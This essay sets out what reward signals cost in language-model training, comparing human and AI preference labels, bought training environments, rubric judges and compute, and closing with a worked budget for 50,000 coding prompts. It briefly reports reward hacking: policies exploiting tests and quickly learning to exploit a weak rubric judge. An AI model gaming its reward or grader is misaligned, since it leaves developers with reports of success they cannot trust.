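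The gap was narrower in 2023. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a Google paper comparing AI feedback with human feedback, estimated that having a person compare two summaries of a Reddit post would cost $0.67, and having a model do it at GPT-4's prices would cost $0.06. The human figure assumed 304 words of reading at about 11 cents per 50 words, based on Google Cloud's labelling rates. The AI figure covered two calls to the model, one for each order of the summaries. Neither figure included the cost of training labellers, hiring experts or setting up the automatic labelling.

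The price of a label depends heavily on how much the labeller has to read. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech, which came to 8.3 cents per comment, while GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent per comment. A lawyer who earns $300 an hour and needs ten minutes to compare two long answers costs $50 per comparison.

Such wages exist, but they vary a great deal. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* for 4 December 2026, median advertised pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). For less specialised work, Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers graduates $50 to $60 an hour to write research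 questions, answers and evaluation materials. AI companies pay the suppliers more than these wages, to cover management and profit.

Developers usually buy comparisons in bulk. In the *RLHF Book Full Text*, Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than later ones because of poor quality, and data goes stale if it isn't used in training in time. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2.

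Quality control requires extra labels that never enter the training set. Ziegler and colleagues reported only the labels they used, and noted that in a short run, the test questions and the discarded work of poor labellers could easily outnumber them. The extra was modest in longer runs, and a developer can spread it over several tasks by keeping the labellers who do well. Asking several people the same question also uses up labels. If 5% of questions go to five people each, as in that study, 60,000 labels cover only 50,000 questions.

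### Comparisons made by a model

DeepSeek avoided nearly all of these costs when it built R1's helpfulness reward model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, and the team kept 66,000 pairs whose scores clearly differed. The kept pairs alone took 264,000 judgements, which would cost $2,640 at one cent each. Human comparisons of the same pairs would cost $66,000 at $1 each.

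Inexpensive labels can be inaccurate. In *HRLAIF* (2024), paying three people to compare one pair of answers cost ¥6.3, while using GPT-3.5 to label all nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32. But GPT-3.5's labels were right only 55.6% of the time on maths problems. A more careful procedure with several stages raised accuracy to 80.0% and the cost to ¥0.35 per prompt, so most of the improvement came from asking better questions rather than paying for more computing.

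Google's reward models also predicted people's choices less accurately when trained on AI labels than on human ones. Accuracy was 74.2% with AI labels and 79.3% with human labels for summaries, and 67.8% and 76.0% for helpful replies in a conversation. Yet people liked the resulting policies about equally. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased. He adds that AI companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, despite its price.

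### Problems, tests and simulated software

Checking a number against a known answer costs almost nothing, but someone has to supply the problem and the answer. For newer kinds of tasks, supplying them has become a large business.

Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people who build or use training environments. An environment is the software a model works in, such as a copy of a shopping site, and it can support many tasks. Interviewees mostly put the price of a task, including its grader, at $200 to $2,000, though rare tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

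Developers can also collect coding tasks automatically instead of having people write them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a process that began with 450,000 code changes on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program confirmed that some tests failed before the change and passed after it. Only 21,336 tasks, or about 5%, remained. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2.

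Running tests on an answer costs more than checking whether a number matches the correct one, because each tested answer needs its own isolated copy of the software. Large developers run thousands of these copies at once.

Tests also need upkeep. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that stopping reward hacking takes many rounds of corrections. Developers may also replace a task with a harder one once the policy passes it about 70% of the time. If the policy never passes a task, the developer may have to pay another person to attempt it to find out whether it is possible. But developers can reuse environments for later models, whereas comparisons lose value as the policy's answers change.

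The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI, drawing on The Information's reporting, puts Anthropic's 2025 computing costs for research and development at $4.1 billion. Barber and Denain expect computing to remain the much larger expense, and cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

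### Writing and applying rubrics

A model can write a rubric for a few cents, but as of January 2026 people still wrote most of the rubrics that AI companies used, according to Kourabi and Patel. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of contractors each wrote a question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria. Each task took several hours. At $50 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $150, which is close to the price of a cheap coding task.

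The cost of applying the rubric grows with training, because a language model has to read every answer. Scoring each rubric item in a separate call multiplies that cost by the number of items. A weaker judge is cheaper, but the earlier experiments with GPT-4o-mini showed that a policy can quickly learn to exploit one.

### The policy's own computing

In 2022 reinforcement learning added little to the computing needed to train a language model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining figure.

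DeepSeek published a similar breakdown for R1, assuming that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These figures leave out staff, earlier trials on a smaller model and the pretraining of V3. Pretraining took 2.8 million GPU-hours, and the work in the table took about 5% of that. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Generating each answer, checking it and updating the policy took 68 seconds of GPU time, or 4 cents.

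Other estimates for 2025 are similar. Kourabi and Patel's outside estimates put post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, at about 5% of pretraining compute for Qwen and probably under 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. The share has probably risen since, because developers have been expanding reinforcement learning quickly. Lambert writes in the *RLHF Book Full Text* that a single experiment on how reinforcement learning scales can now take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, trained for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly as many as in DeepSeek's table, for a model about a twentieth of the size.

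Verifiable rewards contribute to this growth because they encourage long reasoning and are hard enough to exploit that developers can train for longer, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Hard problems require even more compute. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, 16 attempts have only a 28% chance of including a success, and GRPO learns nothing if they all fail. Generating 64 attempts raises the chance to 73% but takes four times as much compute.

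### A budget for 50,000 prompts

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 50,000 requests for short programs. People can compare the answers, a program can test them, and a judge can grade them against a rubric. The budget below rests on these assumptions:

- The policy writes 16 answers per prompt and goes through the prompts once, which makes 800,000 answers.
- Generating an answer and learning from it costs 4 cents, as for R1-Zero.
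- People compare one pair of answers per prompt for $1, and quality control adds 20%.
- Fitting the reward model costs $1,000, and scoring an answer with it costs a hundredth of a cent.
- The problems already have tests. Preparing each problem costs 10 cents, and testing an answer costs a tenth of a cent.
- A model writes each rubric for 5 cents, and a judge grades each answer in a single call for 1 cent.
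- For upkeep, the developer buys 10,000 new comparisons and refits the reward model once. With the other two rewards, people review 2,000 scored answers at $5 each, and any corrections are free.

The prices for training the policy, human comparisons and judge calls follow the figures above. The others are guesses.

| Cost | Reward model | Checking program | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $61,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
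| Scoring | $80 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Upkeep | $13,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Training the policy | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Total | $106,080 | $47,800 | $52,500 |

The checking program costs the least, but only slightly less than the rubric judge. The next table changes one assumption at a time. A dash means the total stays the same.

| Change | Reward model | Checking program | Rubric judge |
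|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons cost $10 | $754,000 | – | – |
| A model makes the comparisons, with four judgements per pair and the same human review as the other rewards | $46,000 | – | – |
| The developer buys new problems with tests for $200 each | – | $10.0 million | – |
| People write the rubrics, at $150 each | – | – | $7.55 million |
| The judge makes a separate call for each of 7.5 rubric items | – | – | $105,000 |
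| Training goes through the prompts ten times | $395,000 | $343,000 | $413,000 |

Which reward is cheapest depends mostly on the price of each problem. The checking program is cheapest only when a problem with tests costs less than about 19 cents. Above that price the rubric judge is cheaper than the program, and above about $1.27 even a reward model built from human comparisons is. Public maths problems and automatically collected code can cost less than these amounts, but tasks written by experts cannot.

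Who makes the comparisons affects the cost almost as much. If a model makes them, the reward model costs $1,300 less than the checking program, but the budget includes so many guesses that this difference is not meaningful.

Longer training reverses the cost order of the other two, because a reward model is expensive to build but very cheap to use, while a judge costs money for every answer it scores. In this budget, the judge becomes more expensive after about 6.2 million answers, somewhat more than R1-Zero generated. A reward model would probably need more upkeep over such a long run, which would raise that number.

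### Whether verifiable rewards are cheaper

Verifiable rewards are cheaper than human comparisons when the answers or tests already exist. If a developer has to commission them, they can cost about a hundred times as much as human comparisons for the same number of prompts.

Companies still buy tasks at these prices because they spend far more computing on each one. The budget allows 64 cents of computing per prompt, whereas Barber and Denain report that Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates about $2,400 per task. At that rate, training on 50,000 tasks would take $120 million of computing, and buying the tasks for $200 each would add $10 million, or about 8%. If faulty tests wasted a tenth of the computing, the loss would be $12 million, more than the tasks cost.
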